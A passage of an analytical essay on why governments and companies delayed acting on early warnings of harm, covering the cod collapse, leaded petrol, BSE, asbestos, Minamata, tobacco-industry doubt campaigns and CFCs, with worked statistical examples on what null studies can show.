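For about a century before 1950, fishing crews took some 250,000 tonnes of northern cod a year off Newfoundland and Labrador, with no obvious decline in the stock. European trawlers then began to fish the offshore spawning grounds. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a briefing for the Canadian Parliament, the catch peaked at 800,000 tonnes in 1968 and fell to a low of 139,000 in 1978. Canada extended its fishing zone to 200 miles in 1977, and the stock partly recovered before collapsing again, this time under Canadian management.

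The government had plenty of warning before the fish stock collapsed. In a chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Costs, justice and innovation* (2013), Marc Le Menestrel and Julian Rode describe how fishers working near the coast saw their catches fall, protested against the offshore fleet and commissioned a report. Press coverage of the report led to an official reappraisal. According to the European Environment Agency, people had set out the pros and cons of early action before the collapse. But the government did little, because the size of the stock was uncertain while the cost of cutting catches was high and immediate.

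The Canadian government delayed action on its collapsing cod stock to protect fishers' incomes. It set a 1992 quota larger than the previous year's entire catch. *The collapse of North Atlantic Cod* (2015), a post on the economics blog Pannell Discussions, reports that the stock was by then at about 1 per cent of its original size and that the boats could not have found enough fish to fill the quota. In July 1992 the fisheries minister closed the fishery, intending the closure to last two years. About 30,000 people lost their work, and catches were still minimal in 2015.

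Such a delay makes the necessary cut larger. Suppose a fish stock of 1,000,000 tonnes grows by 20 per cent a year, so a fleet can take 200,000 tonnes a year indefinitely. If the fleet takes 250,000, the stock shrinks, adds less the next year, and shrinks faster. At the start, a cut of 50,000 tonnes would stop the decline. After five years only 628,000 tonnes remain, and the fleet would have to cut its catch by 124,000 tonnes, about half. In the ninth year the fish run out. Real stocks vary much more than this, which makes the trend harder to see, but a government that finds this year's cut too painful will still tend to face a larger one next year.

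The people who lose from a cut also know who they are. A smaller quota puts particular boats and fish plants out of business within months, while the gains go to whoever is fishing a decade later. The same is true of pollution controls. CHE (2013), a health and environment network, cites an estimate that controls on CFCs prevented 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts, but none of the people spared can know that they were.

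Economic analysis can reinforce the preference for waiting. Economists usually discount future losses, counting a later loss as smaller than the same loss today. At 10 per cent a year, the rate that American analysts used for lead in petrol, €100 of harm in thirty years counts as about €6. At 1.4 per cent, close to the rate in the British government's Stern review of climate change, it counts as about €66.

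The catches and quotas are on record, but why ministers set the quotas so high is in dispute. An official review panel under Harris blamed weak science in 1989. Chisholm, in a master's paper on the collapse, argues that politicians used the weakness of the science to promote economic policies that overexploited the stock. Le Menestrel and Rode repeat an accusation that the fisheries department (which they wrongly place in the United States) presented biased results. Both explanations could be right, since an uncertain estimate leaves a minister free to choose the least painful figure. More recently, Owens reported in *Want to Save a Failing Fishery?* (2021) that researchers had modelled catches back to 1508 and concluded that the fishery could have survived to this day but for short-term thinking decades before the closure. Their model shows that lower catches would have saved the cod, but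 not that a minister at the time could have known how low was low enough.

### How leaded petrol kept out its alternatives

In 1921 researchers at General Motors discovered that adding tetraethyl lead to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which allowed more powerful engines. Lead was a known poison, and in October 1922 a chemist warned the US Public Health Service that the additive could seriously threaten public health. Leaded petrol went on sale in February 1923. Beginning in 1924, at least 13 men making the additive died and more than 300 became psychotic.

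The companies suspended sales of leaded petrol, and in 1925 the Surgeon General held a one-day conference on whether to allow it. Needleman and Gee report in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* (2013) that many experts there warned of likely harm. An alcohol additive worked as well as lead, and experts judged it cleaner, but industry executives insisted that no alternative existed. *Ethyl lead gas history* calls that claim false. The United States chose lead, and other countries followed.

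Historians had almost no company records to check the executives' claim against until 1991. That year, according to *Charles F. Kettering and the 1921 discovery of tetraethyl lead*, the General Motors Institute released some 80 feet of files from the office of Thomas Midgley, who had worked on the additive. Mikael Skou Andersen and David Owain Clubb, writing for the European Environment Agency, say that the industry rejected the alternatives because it could not patent them and would have earned much less. The motive is plausible, but their chapter takes it from an earlier article and quotes no document in which an executive states it.

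Leaded petrol then became locked in in several ways. Refineries and engines came to depend on the additive. The European Environment Agency has observed that, with technologies in general, owners of large plants usually want to recover their investment before they accept a serious restriction. The companies also paid for almost all the research on leaded petrol for about forty years, so few outsiders had the expertise to challenge it. The price drivers paid for the fuel also didn't include the cost of the damage it caused.

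Andersen and Clubb put that damage at €1.50 for each gram of lead emitted in a city, counting only the income children lost because lead lowered their intelligence. Until the 1970s a litre of petrol contained about a gram of lead, so by this estimate leaded petrol cost European countries 4 to 6 per cent of their national income every year. The estimate is rough because it applies an urban figure to petrol burned everywhere, which makes it too high, and omits heart disease in adults, which makes it too low. But even a tenth of that amount would have been a large hidden subsidy for lead over alcohol.

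Sales of leaded petrol kept growing until the mid-1970s, when the fuel released about 200,000 tonnes of lead a year in both the United States and Europe. By then independent scientists had shown that people carried hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than before the industrial revolution. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the 2013 chapter, measured the lead that had built up in children's milk teeth and linked it to lower intelligence. Economists put a monetary value on the loss (one IQ point costs a person roughly 2 to 3 per cent of lifetime income), which helped persuade the Reagan administration to phase lead out of petrol.

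In Europe, phasing out leaded petrol became easier once the equipment and the price had changed. New cars needed catalytic converters, which leaded fuel ruins. Germany taxed leaded and unleaded petrol at different rates from 1985, and several neighbours copied it. When the European Union banned leaded petrol in 2000, hardly anyone protested. This suggests that, for much of the time, the question of who would pay had been a bigger obstacle than any technical need for lead. But replacing a locked-in product has its own dangers. Refiners in the United States turned to MTBE, and regulators, pleased to have a simple answer to lead, seem to have given little formal attention to bioethanol or better engines.

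### Benefits that nobody checked: DES

Leaded petrol worked as its makers claimed, but DES, a drug prescribed to prevent miscarriage, did not work in certain groups of mothers. The 1953 trial data showed that it also did harm, though few people seem to have understood this at the time. Doctors only gradually prescribed less DES, manufacturers kept marketing it, and regulators took no action.

Nobody can fairly blame doctors in the 1950s for failing to predict the cancers in the daughters of treated women, but the doctors did not need to predict them to reject the treatment. A treatment is worth giving if its benefit, *B*, is greater than *pH*, where *p* is the probability of an unknown harm and *H* is the size of that harm. When *B* is zero, the treatment fails this test for any *p* above zero. A regulator who had acted on the trial would have prevented some of the cancers without suspecting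 that they were possible.

The same neglect is common with products that do have some use. Despite the 1950s rule that the benefits of radiation must justify its use, surveys around the end of the century found that a large proportion of medical X-rays were of doubtful value. With DES, the order of events is much clearer than the reasons for them. The European Environment Agency's 2001 conclusions do not show whether doctors had read the trial and disbelieved it, thought it did not apply to their patients, or had never heard of it. Commercial pressure is clearer in the drug's use as a growth promoter for cattle. The United States temporarily lifted its ban on that use in 1974 after lobbying by farmers, although alternatives were available.

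### Divided responsibility

Sometimes the evidence was sufficient but no single person or office had all of it. Clinicians strongly influenced the standards for asbestos and radiation, and they concentrated on illness that appeared quickly. They paid less attention to the slow diseases that epidemiologists and toxicologists studied. Governments had set up their sulphur dioxide controls to protect human health, and they were slow to react to evidence of damage to lakes and forests. In the 1950s they had reduced urban smog partly by building taller chimneys, which carried the pollution further away.

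Government departments can be as isolated from each other as academic disciplines are. Britain's agriculture ministry waited about 17 months after it was first alerted to BSE before telling the Department of Health, and did so then only because it needed health officials to agree that sick cattle could stay in the human food supply. The Swann committee had seen the danger of such divisions in the 1960s and proposed a single advisory body for antibiotics used in people, animals and food preservation. No country took up the proposal for many years.

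Action may also stall because levels of government disagree or a new government reverses policy. In California in the 1930s, the state agency wanted to restrict sardine fishing, but the federal Bureau of Fisheries opposed limits because they would hurt business. A later change of government reversed the state's conservation programme. In Britain, a commission recommended minimum standards for processing animal waste in 1979, and a new government withdrew the resulting regulations that year as a burden on industry. Nobody knows whether those standards would have prevented BSE. The same party was still in office in 1996, when it introduced similar standards in response to the BSE crisis.

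Merging responsibilities can also delay action. The agriculture ministry was slow over BSE partly because it had to both promote farming and protect people who ate farm products. The US Department of Agriculture had a comparable conflict over pesticides in the Great Lakes before the Environmental Protection Agency existed. The US Department of Energy also had conflicting duties, because it had to produce nuclear weapons cheaply and protect the workers who handled beryllium for them. Giving such duties to separate bodies removes the conflict, but warnings then have to pass between them. The evidence that divided responsibilities cause delay is firmer than the evidence for most other causes, because statutes set out who was responsible for what, and files show when one department wrote to another. It is less certain how much the divisions mattered, since better-informed health officials might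 still have given way to the agriculture ministry.

### When more research postpones a decision

After the 1925 conference on leaded petrol, the Surgeon General's committee asked for public funds to continue the investigation under his supervision (US Public Health Service, *Proceedings of a Conference to Determine Whether or Not There Is a Public Health Question*, 1925). The request was sensible, but sales resumed before the investigation was complete. For several decades afterward there was almost no independent research, and the company that sold leaded petrol funded most of the studies that might have shown it was harmful.

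The 2001 editors called this kind of postponement "paralysis by analysis" and attributed it to either too much information or too little political will. Officials overwhelmed by conflicting studies need help weighing them, but officials who do not want to act will find a reason not to in any body of evidence. The US Supreme Court's benzene decision added a third possible cause, a law that requires a willing regulator to collect more evidence. All three look alike from outside, and the case studies seldom contain the private letters or minutes that would show which one caused a delay.

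Research may also fail to reduce the uncertainty. When Canadian scientists added more biological data to a mathematical model of how fish species interact, its predictions became less certain. A fisheries minister who promised to act once the science was settled could end up waiting indefinitely.

Researchers also don't necessarily study what decision-makers most need to know. Grandjean and colleagues searched 78 environmental and toxicology journals for seven substances from the 2001 report, among them asbestos, benzene and PCBs. They found 5,876 articles from 2000 to 2009 with one of the substances in the title, about 40 per cent of all such articles since 1899. Yet in 1984 the US National Research Council had found that 78 per cent of the industrial chemicals produced in the largest amounts lacked even minimal toxicity data, and later checks showed little improvement. Grandjean blames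 a scientific tradition that rewards repeated confirmation, along with the habits of institutions and funders. The counts are solid, although some of those articles will have dealt with practical questions such as how to clean up PCBs.

In 1969, Swann's committee asked for research on farm antibiotics but didn't want action to wait for it. The committee admitted gaps in its knowledge but said the evidence was sufficient for action, and warned that "the cry for more research" should not hold up its recommendations. The European Environment Agency later proposed that anyone who calls for research should state the exact question, how long an answer will take, who will pay, and whether protective action should come before or after the research. Stating those details would have exposed the weakness of the arrangement for leaded petrol at the outset.

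### Economic incentive and self-serving bias

Le Menestrel and Rode asked why companies in both volumes had so rarely taken precautions. Their economic explanation is that managers may understand a warning, but their task is to maximise profit, so they consider harm to other people only if it could bring lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Their psychological explanation is self-serving bias, the tendency to interpret ambiguous evidence in one's own favour. Early evidence of a hazard is nearly always ambiguous, and a manager affected by this bias sincerely believes that the product is safe.

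The economic explanation fits cases where the hazard threatened a business instead of supporting one. Oyster farmers at Arcachon in France backed restrictions on tributyltin, a poison used in ship paint, because it endangered their stock. Beekeepers fought for recognition of the evidence against the insecticide Gaucho, and Newfoundland's inshore fishers campaigned against the offshore fleet. But these cases don't help to choose between the two explanations, because oyster farmers with a self-serving bias would also have found the evidence against tributyltin convincing.

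Records of what managers believed in private would help distinguish self-deception from deliberate deception. If they admitted a danger in internal papers and denied it in public, they were not deceiving themselves. Such papers exist for the tobacco industry, which deliberately produced doubt about the dangers of its product. For the Manville Corporation, a large American asbestos company, Le Menestrel and Rode rely on a 1994 article by Bill Sells, which quotes a Manville president as saying that "the blunder was denial" and that managers had been unwilling or unable to believe in the long-term consequences. This is weak evidence for self-deception because the company had filed for bankruptcy in 1982 over asbestos claims, and denial reflects less badly on its managers than concealment.

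Manville's later conduct is just as hard to interpret. In 1986 it learned that its fibreglass might be linked to cancer, and it soon labelled the product a possible carcinogen against its lawyers' wishes. About five years later, researchers concluded that the excess of cancers was too small to justify the label, but the company had benefited commercially from its openness. Le Menestrel and Rode see this as a change of culture, but asbestos claims had just bankrupted the company, so it also had a strong financial reason to warn its customers early.

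Some misjudgements seem to have little to do with profit. Asbestos workers used to point to the healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party as evidence that the dust was harmless, overlooking the colleagues who had died. The workers had jobs to protect, but they also had the most to lose if they were wrong. Le Menestrel and Rode support the psychological explanation mainly with general research on how people judge risks, much of which did not involve executives or industrial hazards. That research makes self-deception likely in these cases but does not establish it in any one of them.

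Taxes and strict liability should change managers' behaviour if they are responding to incentives, but the threat of future damages will have less effect if they sincerely believe the product is safe, because they do not expect to pay. An assurance bond could work in either case. A company deposits enough money to cover the worst plausible damage before it starts, and gets it back as it shows that the damage is smaller or has not occurred. Before the *Deepwater Horizon* oil spill of 2010, BP had not installed an acoustic safety device that cost $500,000. After the spill, Robert Costanza and colleagues imagined a bond of $50 billion for drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, hundreds of times the legal limit on liability. But a bond that large could also keep out small companies with useful and fairly safe inventions.

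### When waiting was reasonable

Le Menestrel and Rode caution against blaming companies with hindsight, since some managers may have thought in good faith that the evidence was too weak. Governments can make the same defence. In 1925 an official could reasonably have doubted that tetraethyl lead in fuel would harm the public, because the known victims had handled it in concentrated form and nobody had measured what small amounts in street air did to children. Needleman's evidence came about half a century later. But the defence is weaker because alcohol was available as an alternative additive, so drivers could have kept better engines during a pause for research.

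Delay was easier to defend in the cod fishery, at least at first. The stock had supported large catches for a century and had partly recovered after 1977. Closing the fishery in the early 1980s would have ruined many coastal towns because of a disputed estimate. The 1992 quota is much harder to defend because it followed further official reviews in 1989 and 1990. Ministers could also have made smaller cuts earlier, which would have cost less than closure while still protecting some of the stock if the pessimists proved right.

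Waiting for better evidence also makes sense only if someone is collecting it. Vets in Britain identified BSE in 1986, and the agriculture ministry's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves. The ministry did not start research to check this until 1989, and it eventually found that cows did pass it on. Experiments on whether cattle could catch scrapie, the sheep disease that many scientists suspected was the source of BSE, did not begin until 1996.

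## How false reassurance arises and persists

While the British agriculture ministry put off that research, ministers kept saying there was no evidence that BSE could harm people. This was true, but it sounded as if scientists had looked for a danger and found none. The European Environment Agency called this a classic case of mistaking "no evidence of harm" for "evidence of no harm". The mistake produces false reassurance, a claim of safety that the evidence available at the time did not support.

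### What a study that finds nothing can show

Small studies often miss real harm. Suppose a disease normally strikes 1 per cent of people over ten years, and a solvent doubles that risk. Researchers who follow 200 exposed workers for ten years should expect four cases, compared with two if the solvent were harmless. But even with a harmless solvent, chance would produce five or more cases slightly over 5 per cent of the time, so by the usual convention the researchers need at least six before they report an effect. They will see six or more in only about 21 per cent of such studies, and in the rest they will report no significant increase.

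The same calculation for larger studies, all lasting ten years, gives these results:

| Workers followed | Expected cases if the solvent is harmless | Cases actually to be expected | Cases needed to report an effect | Chance of detecting the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 21% |
| 2,000 | 20 | 40 | 29 | 97% |
| 2,000, half of them wrongly counted as exposed | 20 | 30 | 29 | 60% |
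| 2,000, with a disease that takes 20 years to appear | 20 | 20 | 29 | 3% |

In a small study, the confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) at least gives some warning. If researchers find four cases among the 200 workers, the interval runs from about half to five times the normal risk, which shouldn't reassure anyone. Philippe Grandjean, writing for the European Environment Agency, recommends looking at the upper end of the interval, which indicates how large a harm the study could have missed.

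A study that ends too early gives no such warning. In the last row of the table, researchers who found 20 cases would calculate an upper limit of about one and a half times the normal risk. This would seem to rule out a doubling of the risk that was still ten years away, and studying more workers would only make the researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

Scientists who plan a study commonly accept a 20 per cent chance of missing a real effect but only a 5 per cent chance of reporting a false one. Many monitoring programmes miss real effects far more often. Grandjean cites a 2007 analysis of marine mammal surveys, which found that biologists would fail to detect 72 to 90 per cent of precipitous declines in various whale species and 55 per cent of those in polar bears. He mistakenly infers that more than half of the world's polar bears would have to disappear before anyone could call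 the decrease significant, but the figure is the share of declines that surveys would miss, not the share of bears lost. Even so, a survey that shows no significant decline is weak evidence that the animals are safe.

### BSE and British beef

BSE is a fatal brain disease of cattle, similar to scrapie in sheep and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease (CJD) in people. Cattle caught it from feed that contained the remains of other animals. One theory was that these included sheep with scrapie, and that BSE was simply scrapie in a new host. People had eaten sheep with scrapie without any sign of harm, so if the theory was right, beef was probably safe too.

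*‘Mad cow disease’ 1980s–2000*, van Zwanenberg and Millstone's chapter in the 2001 report, describes two weaknesses in that argument. Nobody knew whether BSE came from scrapie, and experiments published in 1987 indicated that once a strain of scrapie had jumped to a new species, scientists could not predict which others it would infect. Officials understood this. Early in 1988 a senior official told colleagues that there was no evidence people could catch the disease, "but we cannot say there is no risk".

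At that stage a partial precaution would have been cheap. Farmers had sold most of about 1,200 visibly sick cattle for human food, and buying those animals to destroy them would have cost roughly £1.5 million. Eradicating the disease would have meant slaughtering almost the whole national herd, at a cost of £12 billion to £15 billion. In February 1988 officials recommended buying and destroying the sick cattle. The agriculture minister, John MacGregor, refused because he could not see where the offsetting savings would come from and thought the measure would hurt exports. The ministry had already told its scientists not to discuss the disease with outsiders. It had also decided against making farmers report cases, partly because the public might conclude that meat or milk was dangerous.

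The government set up a small advisory committee in mid-1988 under the zoologist Richard Southwood. At its first meeting, the committee insisted that sick cattle be kept out of food, and the government agreed. But infected cattle look healthy for years, and the committee did not recommend keeping the brains of apparently healthy animals out of food. Southwood explained in 1996 that "we felt it was a no-goer", because the ministry already thought the committee's proposals revolutionary. The committee had made a political judgement that ministers could present as scientific advice. The government banned brains and certain other offal in November 1989, after pet food and meat companies had told the ministry they would remove the material themselves. By one estimate, people ate about 30,000 cattle in the late stages of infection between mid-1988 and the end of 1989.

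In May 1990 a later advisory committee, SEAC, told the government that it would not be justified in stating categorically that there was no risk. On 7 June the agriculture minister told the House of Commons there was "clear scientific evidence that British beef is perfectly safe". SEAC also drafted a paper for the Chief Medical Officer that year which acknowledged that some offal still on sale had occasionally shown low levels of infection. Officials circulated the draft for amendments, and the one who sent it to ministers assured them that the "most potentially inflammatory pieces of drafting" had gone.

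After ministers called beef perfectly safe, any further precaution looked like an admission that it wasn't. Meat that machines strip from the bone can contain infectious nerve tissue. Officials discussed this in September 1989 and agreed not to raise it, since conceding one danger would make it hard to deny others. In 1990 environmental health officers who inspected slaughterhouses proposed that workers cut the meat from a cow's head before opening the skull, which would have cost little. Civil servants persuaded ministers to reject the idea because it would lead to demands for more controls. Slaughterhouses also had little reason to take the existing rules seriously. A representative of the enforcement officers said they had been given the impression that the rules were "a bit of window dressing", and unannounced inspections in 1995 found 48 per cent of the slaughterhouses visited breaking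 the offal rules.

The ministry's message also limited research. Officials kept Britain's Public Health Laboratory Service, which normally tracked new diseases, out of BSE policy. According to the Chief Medical Officer for Wales, they feared that involving it would mean admitting a possible risk to people. The ministry owned every infected cattle brain and was very reluctant to share samples with leading American scientists. Nobody surveyed slaughtered cattle at random for hidden infection until 1999, and that survey covered only animals already barred from human food.

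Evidence against the scrapie theory came anyway. From 1990, researchers found that domestic cats, which do not catch scrapie, could catch BSE from food. In 1995, doctors began to find an unusual form of CJD in very young patients. On 20 March 1996, the government announced that BSE had probably spread to people.

Whether this was dishonest is still disputed. A public inquiry under the judge Lord Phillips concluded that the government "did not lie", that the ministry had no policy of favouring farmers over consumers, and that officials sincerely believed the risk was remote (BSE Inquiry, *Executive Summary of the Report of the Inquiry*, 2000). It called the campaign of reassurance a mistake. The Independent quoted its finding that officials felt "in their heart of hearts" that human deaths would never happen. But Nick Brown, a later agriculture minister, told the Commons that ministers had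 known of civil servants' concerns about human health since February 1988 and had not shared them with the public (Hansard, 2001). Van Zwanenberg and Millstone think the inquiry's own evidence contradicts its more lenient conclusions.

Both sides can be partly right, because officials may have honestly believed that the risk was small, but the claim that there was none was false on the evidence they had. The edited draft shows that at least some of them knew how far the evidence fell short of supporting that claim. Phillips recommended that advisers not water down a risk assessment for fear of alarming people. In a passage quoted by emfs.info, he also endorsed reducing a possible risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which requires weighing each measure's effect against its cost. A government cannot do this openly once it has declared the risk to be zero.

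By 10 February 2025, variant CJD had killed 178 people in the United Kingdom, and no known patients were still alive, according to the National CJD Research & Surveillance Unit (2025). At the end of the 1990s, scientists had thought the final toll could be anywhere from about a hundred to a million. It was near the low end of that range, but no one could have known that in 1990. By 1998 the government also expected to spend £4.2 billion on the crisis between 1996 and 2001, and Britain had lost beef exports worth £700 million a year.

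### Better conditions, healthy survivors and proper use

Asbestos companies had a more plausible argument than the British government. They could say, as the physician Montague Murray had in 1906, that factories had become cleaner. They could also treat the hazard as a recent discovery. In 1938 the chairman of Turner & Newall, a large British asbestos company, told shareholders that its directors had learned of the danger only "within comparatively recent years". The International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *Thirty years on the asbestos frontline* contrasts his statement with the warnings of 1898 and 1906. By 1934 Thomas Legge, a former chief medical inspector of factories, had written that chances to prevent asbestos disease were "badly missed", words that Gee and Greenberg quote at the start of their chapter.

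A lower dose is a good reason to expect less disease, but not to expect none. The same applies to replacing a harmful material. Manufacturers first replaced asbestos with other minerals with fibres of similar size, which turned out to carry similar, though much smaller, risks. The European Environment Agency suspects that this kind of reassurance is becoming more common, because technologies now change so fast that the version researchers have shown to be harmful is often no longer on sale.

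The asbestos workers who pointed to healthy pensioners at the firm's Christmas party were judging the danger of the dust by its survivors. If dust kills 50 of every 100 workers before retirement instead of 5, fewer pensioners will come to the party, but they may look just as healthy. Telling the two cases apart would require a list of everyone the firm had ever employed, with their dates of death. Scientists make a similar mistake when they study men still at work and apply the results to everyone else, because sick workers tend to leave and factories do not employ infants or frail old people.

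Regulators also gave assurances that held only if people used a product as intended. PCBs escaped from supposedly closed equipment in the Japanese rice oil poisoning of 1968, and again in a very similar accident in Taiwan in 1979. American officials underestimated how much MTBE would leak from storage tanks at petrol stations. Expert committees assessed the authorised use of growth hormones in cattle and paid little attention to farmers who gave higher doses or injected the hormones in the wrong place. Even with trained hospital staff, the radiation dose for the same examination could vary by a factor of 100.

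All these assessments could have been correct about the product and still wrong about how people used it. This kind of false reassurance is among the hardest to excuse, because checking how people behave is usually easier than discovering an unknown disease. In 2001 the World Trade Organization's appeal body ruled that "controlled use" of asbestos could not be relied on to protect workers.

### The placenta at Minamata

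In May 1956 doctors in Minamata, a Japanese coastal town, reported an unknown disease of the nervous system. The patients had eaten fish and shellfish from a bay where the Chisso company's chemical factory discharged waste containing methylmercury. Some infants in the same fishing families had what looked like cerebral palsy. They had never eaten the fish, and most of their mothers had few or no symptoms. Doctors at the time believed the placenta protected a fetus from poisons, so they did not count these children as victims.

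The physician Masazumi Harada met two brothers with the same symptoms, only one of whom had been diagnosed with Minamata disease. Their mother told him that the younger boy had never eaten the fish but that she had eaten it while she was pregnant. Autopsies supported her explanation, and in 1962 the authorities recognised that sixteen children had been poisoned before birth. Methylmercury crosses the placenta easily and reaches higher levels in the fetus than in the mother, so the mother's good health was no evidence that her child was safe.

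In his chapter for the European Environment Agency, Grandjean lists the belief that the placenta protects the fetus among nine assumptions that misled early evaluations of hazards. Such an assumption does more damage than a gap in knowledge because it leads experts to explain away what they see. Analysts made a similar mistake when they set aside satellite readings of severe ozone loss as suspect.

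The doctors at Minamata made an honest mistake, but Chisso, the company that owned the factory, acted dishonestly. In 1959 Hajime Hosokawa, the director of the factory's hospital, fed factory waste to a cat, which developed Minamata disease. Chisso kept the result secret. That December it opened a treatment plant that could not remove methylmercury, and many people believed the problem was over. The factory continued to release mercury until 1968.

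### Honest error and manufactured doubt

The best evidence of deliberate false reassurance comes from private tobacco industry papers that leaks and lawsuits made public in the 1990s. In 1953 Claude Teague, a chemist at the cigarette company R. J. Reynolds, reviewed the medical literature and concluded that clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In January 1954, Reynolds and other companies told the readers of more than 400 newspapers that there was no proof cigarettes caused the disease, and promised to fund research. In a 1969 memo describing the strategy, an executive at another company, Brown & Williamson, wrote, "Doubt is our product".

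The strategy worked because the companies only had to sustain doubt that cigarettes were harmful, not prove them safe, and critics can find some weakness in almost any study. David Michaels, an epidemiologist who later ran the American workplace safety agency OSHA, took the title of *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008) from the memo. In the book, he argued that makers of other hazardous products had adopted the same methods and often hired the same consultants.

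*Merchants of Doubt* (2010), by the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway, describes a small group of American physicists who disputed the evidence on smoking, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change. One of them, Frederick Seitz, had overseen a research programme for the tobacco company R. J. Reynolds, but Oreskes and Conway thought the group's main motive was hostility to government regulation. Their evidence of what the men did is strong, though they inferred the motive from the men's careers and writings. If that inference is right, some people who spread unjustified doubt believed what they were saying.

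Statistical significance is a respectable scientific standard, but it can also be used to give false reassurance, as it was in the fight over second-hand smoke. In 1998 the World Health Organization's cancer agency published a study in which non-smokers who lived with smokers had 16 per cent more lung cancer than other non-smokers. The confidence interval ran from 7 per cent less to 44 per cent more, so the result was not statistically significant. A British newspaper announced that passive smoking did not cause cancer, but later research confirmed that it does.

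Industry groups promoted a code of "Good Epidemiological Practice", which many researchers at first welcomed. Some critics wanted to disregard any study that found less than a doubling of risk. Such a rule would exclude some of the most important hazards. If a disease kills 200 people in every 1,000, a 25 per cent increase means 50 more deaths, whereas doubling the deaths from a disease that kills one person in 1,000 adds only one.

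Scientists depend on criticism to find mistakes, and a company can be right about a flaw in research that threatens its profits, so criticising a study is not in itself evidence of bad faith. The private documents that would show a critic's motives usually become public decades later, if at all. A more practical test is whether critics hold reassuring studies to the same standard and support research that could prove the critics wrong. Tobacco companies did not hold reassuring studies to the same standard. Neither did those asbestos companies that, according to the British Safety Council opinion article *Climate change*, paid for research and suppressed unfavourable findings.

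### What happened to people who gave warnings

Herbert Needleman, who linked lead in children's teeth to lower intelligence, was accused of scientific dishonesty in the early 1990s, but a university hearing board found no misconduct. According to the European Environment Agency, reports on pollution in the Great Lakes were suppressed and publishers were intimidated. The agency also found unjustified attempts to discredit independent critics over asbestos and BSE, in addition to the dismissals of scientists in the Californian sardine fishery.

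Such treatment also affects people who are not its targets. Grandjean observes that researchers who expect to be attacked fill their papers with words such as "maybe" and "perhaps". Other scientists understand the convention, but a lay reader may conclude that the study proved nothing, and a company can quote the caveats without the findings. He also suspects that the risk of attack is one reason researchers prefer to study hazards that everyone already accepts.

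People who correctly warn of a danger can also misjudge its size. In 1990 Richard Lacey, a British microbiologist, called for the slaughter of herds infected with BSE and said that, at worst, the country could lose a generation. A parliamentary committee replied that he seemed to have lost touch with the real world. He was right that people could catch the disease from beef, but his worst case was thousands of times too high. Ministers could have rejected his forecast and still accepted his main point.

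The known cases do not show how common retaliation is. Historians remember Needleman because later research supported him, and they have less reason to record the treatment of someone whose warning proved false. The case studies also leave out scientists who gave a warning and suffered no consequences.

### How much proof of safety is enough

In many of these cases, people demanded stronger proof of harm than of safety. British ministers wanted evidence that BSE had infected people before they would admit a risk, but they called beef "perfectly safe" without comparable evidence. After scientists showed that benzene caused cancer in people, opponents of regulation objected that nobody had shown it in animals. The European Environment Agency also noted that some "refutations" were poorly supported, including those of the first findings about PCBs in wildlife.

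Defenders of a product can correctly reply that nobody can prove the absence of harm. If none of *n* people exposed to a product falls ill, researchers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the risk is below about 3/*n*. (With a risk of *p* per person, the chance of seeing no cases is roughly e<sup>−*np*</sup>, which falls to 5 per cent when *np* is about 3.) A trial in which all 3,000 participants stay healthy therefore rules out only risks above about 1 in 1,000. If 50 million people eat the product, up to 50,000 could still fall ill. Ruling out more than 50 illnesses would take a trial of 3 million people. No trial can rule out a kind of harm that nobody has thought to look for, and a regulator who insisted on certainty would have to reject safer substitutes as well.

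But evidence of safety can still be stronger or weaker. Suppose someone thinks the solvent in the earlier example is equally likely to double the risk or have no effect. If the study of 200 workers finds no significant increase, the probability of harm should fall only from 50 to 44 per cent. If the study of 2,000 workers finds none, it should fall to about 3 per cent, provided the follow-up was long enough. With no study, it should stay at 50 per cent, yet "no evidence of harm" accurately describes all three situations.

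Manufacturers can state how large a harm their evidence rules out, for whom, and over what period, so regulators can ask for that and then decide openly whether the remaining risk is worth taking. SEAC moved towards this way of working after 1996. When it advised on the risk from beef sold on the bone, it set out the likely consequences of several options and left the decision to ministers, who chose a ban that lasted about two years.

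## Cases where warnings were acted on sooner

The explanations for delay so far come mostly from cases that went badly. If immediate costs and lock-in cause delay, governments should have moved faster where those obstacles were smaller. Five histories allow a rough check of this. In two, CFCs and the London cholera outbreak of 1854, the authorities acted before scientists had proof. In the other three, countries with much the same evidence made different decisions.

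### CFCs from the first hypothesis to the treaty

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that CFCs threatened the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. CFCs hardly break down in the lower air, so they drift up into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom breaks up an ozone molecule, then a second reaction frees it to break up another, and this repeats thousands of times. IGSD's *How Montreal Protocol Applied Precautionary Principle* (2021) recounts that Paul Crutzen and others had warned, a few years before Molina and Rowland's paper, that nitrogen from human activities could damage the stratosphere.

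The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone. The ban removed about half of American CFC use at little cost, because other propellants and simple pumps worked well enough. The European Community agreed in 1980 to cut its use in sprays by only 30 per cent. Neither restricted CFCs in refrigerators, foams or solvents, which were harder to replace, and by the mid-1980s growth in those uses had brought world production back to roughly its 1974 level.

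On 16 May 1985 Joe Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station was thinning by nearly 50 per cent, according to Modern Building Services' *Scientist whose work led to phase out of CFCs dies*. The following year NASA confirmed from satellite data that a hole formed over all of Antarctica every spring. RealClimate, a blog by climate scientists, notes that the NASA team had already plotted the loss in 1984. The European Environment Agency's account, that analysts had earlier set such satellite readings aside as suspect, therefore looks too simple. In RealClimate's view, the delay came more from poor communication between research groups than from blind trust in software, and others would have reported the hole if Farman had not.

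Benedick (2005), who had been the chief American negotiator, told the US Senate that the treaty talks were contentious and that late opposition from within the Reagan administration made them harder. Twenty-four countries signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without proof that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. The definitive evidence that chlorine was responsible came from NASA research flights over Antarctica that were still under way that month.

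Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer* argues that progress on substitutes was making political action easier long before 1987. This is convincing for sprays, but for refrigerants the prospect of regulation also affected progress on substitutes. DuPont, the largest CFC manufacturer, cut back its search for substitutes around 1980, when new rules seemed unlikely. In 1986 it said it could have them ready in about five years if regulation created a market.

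### Success or late response

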